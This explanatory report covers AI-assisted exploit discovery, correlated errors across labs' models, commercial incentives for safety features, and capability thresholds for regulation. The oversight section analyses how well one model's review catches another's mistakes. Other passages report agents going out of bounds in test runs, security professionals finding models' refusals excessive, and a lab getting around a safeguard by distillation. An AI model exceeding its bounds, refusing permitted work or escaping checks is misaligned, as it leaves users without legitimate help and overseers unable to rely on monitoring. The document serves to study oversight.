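A race in security has a benefit, because the skill used to attack software also helps to fix it. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that the model helped write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown, and that OpenAI sent the software's maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. The Linux work cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per exploit, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). An attacker with an equally good model could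 pay about the same.

### Do different labs' models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from a Stanford leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, two models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

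More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. On the Stanford questions, a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy raised the rate of agreement by about 5.5 percentage points, while sharing a developer raised it by only 2.2. Choosing a second model from another company therefore made the two models' errors only slightly more independent.

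Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all the shared rejections were mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% by chance. If they actually match on 91%, the simplest version of the measure is

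(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

A value of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means complete overlap. Goel and colleagues' version, CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability that each model gives to every option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

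Faulty questions could explain part of this trend. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly appear to share a mistake. Such cases make up a growing share of recorded mistakes as models improve. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 science questions and listed flawed questions among the possible causes of their shared mistakes.

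Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had to pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs for which the right choice was known. They were right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.68), compared with 0.20 for five small open-weight models. Three judges with that correlation are worth

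3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4 independent judges

Each model made only about 30 mistakes, so the estimate is rough. The correlation among the frontier models hardly changed after adjusting for the difficulty of each pair, although this adjustment wouldn't correct errors in the reference answers.

### What can a second lab's model catch?

Suppose three models are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of cases. With a correlation of 0.56 between each pair, the chance that two particular models are both wrong is

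0.1² + 0.56 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 6.0%

The correlation doesn't fully determine how often all three are wrong, but it limits the possible range:

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Second model is wrong when the first is | 10% | 60% |
| All three are wrong | 0.1% | 2–6% |
| At least two are wrong, so a majority vote fails | 2.8% | 6–14% |

A majority vote of three such models could be wrong more often than a single model, which is wrong 10% of the time. In Hossain and colleagues' main test, the majority was right 93.3% of the time and the average judge 92%. On 300 pairs from a dataset about safe answers, however, the majority was right 68% of the time and the average judge 71%.

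A second model can still help, because in this example it gets right 40% of what the first model gets wrong. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But that wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's skill as a reviewer rather than from using two different models. The study is also small, and Song could not fully verify the records of the Claude reviews.

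A model that checks another model's work must be both capable and different from it. In Song's experiment, the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash was no better at reviewing Claude's work than Claude itself. Hossain and colleagues found that frontier and small open-weight models shared few errors. Adding five open-weight judges to a panel of six frontier judges doubled the panel's effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised the accuracy of its majority vote only from 90.0% to 91.5%.

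Similarity can also bias a model that grades others. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after an adjustment for accuracy. A lab that has a rival's model grade its own may therefore get inflated marks if the two models are alike.

Testing the judges on a small set of examples with known answers would reveal some of these problems. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) found that giving less weight to judges that make similar errors worked better than a majority vote. However, all these studies measured wrong answers or missed defects, not whether one lab's model would notice if another lab's model deceived its users or exceeded its instructions.

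### Does safety sell?

Some safety features protect the customer, such as an AI agent's ability to resist malicious instructions hidden in a web page. Google advertises that Carbon resisted every such attack in one benchmark, and OpenAI advertises that GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds in 0.07% of test runs, down from 5.51% for its predecessor. The companies evidently expect buyers to care about these features, though their advertising doesn't show how much buyers would pay for them.

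Other safeguards protect outsiders and can make a product less useful to the person paying for it. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many security professionals found the labs' models often refused their requests. OpenAI responded with two levels of access, described in its *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models with adjusted safeguards, and Daybreak Red gives them its specialised security models. In this case, customer demand led OpenAI to loosen restrictions, but only for people it had vetted.

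Little evidence suggests that customers punish a lab for weakening its public promises. After Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, its revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $17.0 billion in the third. Revenue might have grown faster if Anthropic had kept the commitment, but any penalty was too small to see. The evidence from governments is mixed. Business Today's *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model for cybersecurity and coding* links to a report that Anthropic had widened an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for US federal agencies, despite a Pentagon blacklist. Neither decision alone shows whether Washington rewards safety.

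One lab's safeguard can lose much of its effect when a rival offers the same capability without it, because attackers can use the rival's model instead. Some security researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. Moonshot reportedly got around a safeguard in a similar way, by switching to distilling Google's and Meta's models.

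A safeguard can still delay misuse if the unprotected models are weaker. Estimates put the open-weight lag on cyber skills in 2026 at around four to seven months, and defenders can use that time to fix flaws. So far, the three labs with the strongest security models have matched each other's restrictions. Google limits access through its Fairwind Program, which *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) describes as open to governments and trusted partners. Anthropic has a similar scheme called Glasswing. These restrictions would be much less effective if a fourth developer released an equally capable model to everyone.

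### Which firms would a rule reach?

A rule for the leading lab alone would be the simplest to enforce, but the lab it covered would keep changing. Google's lead on the Intelligence Index in autumn 2026, for example, lasted a few weeks. A regulator that needed three months to examine the leader's model would often finish after another lab had taken the lead. The rule would also not cover a rival that was almost as capable, and it would give labs a reason to keep their best models private.

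A capability threshold covers more firms as more labs approach the frontier. A rule covering every lab within eight points of the leader on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) would have applied to two of the five main American labs at the end of both 2023 and 2024, three at the end of 2025 and all five on 1 September 2026. When labs are this close together, a small change in a fixed threshold also changes how many firms it covers. On that last date, a threshold of 160 would have covered only OpenAI and Anthropic, while one of 155 would have covered all five and, if the rule applied in China, Moonshot. Five points is only about four months of progress at the frontier. Meta scored 155.2, so measurement error could have decided whether the lower threshold covered it.

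Regulators can check whether a model exceeds a compute threshold before anyone has tested it, but compute is an imperfect guide to capability. If Epoch AI's estimates are right, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have covered Grok 4 but missed GPT-5. A threshold of 10²⁵, the figure in the European Union's AI Act, would have covered both but missed Kimi K2.5. More efficient developers can therefore avoid a compute rule with models nearly as capable as those it covers.

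Specialised models weaken thresholds based on general capability or training compute, because a small model could fall below either one and still be among the best at finding software flaws to attack. Google DeepMind (2026) described Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as a lightweight and cheaper alternative to large security models, and its successor outscored Mythos 5 on CyberGym. A rule based on tests of the dangerous skill itself would cover such a model, but regulators would have to test far more models.
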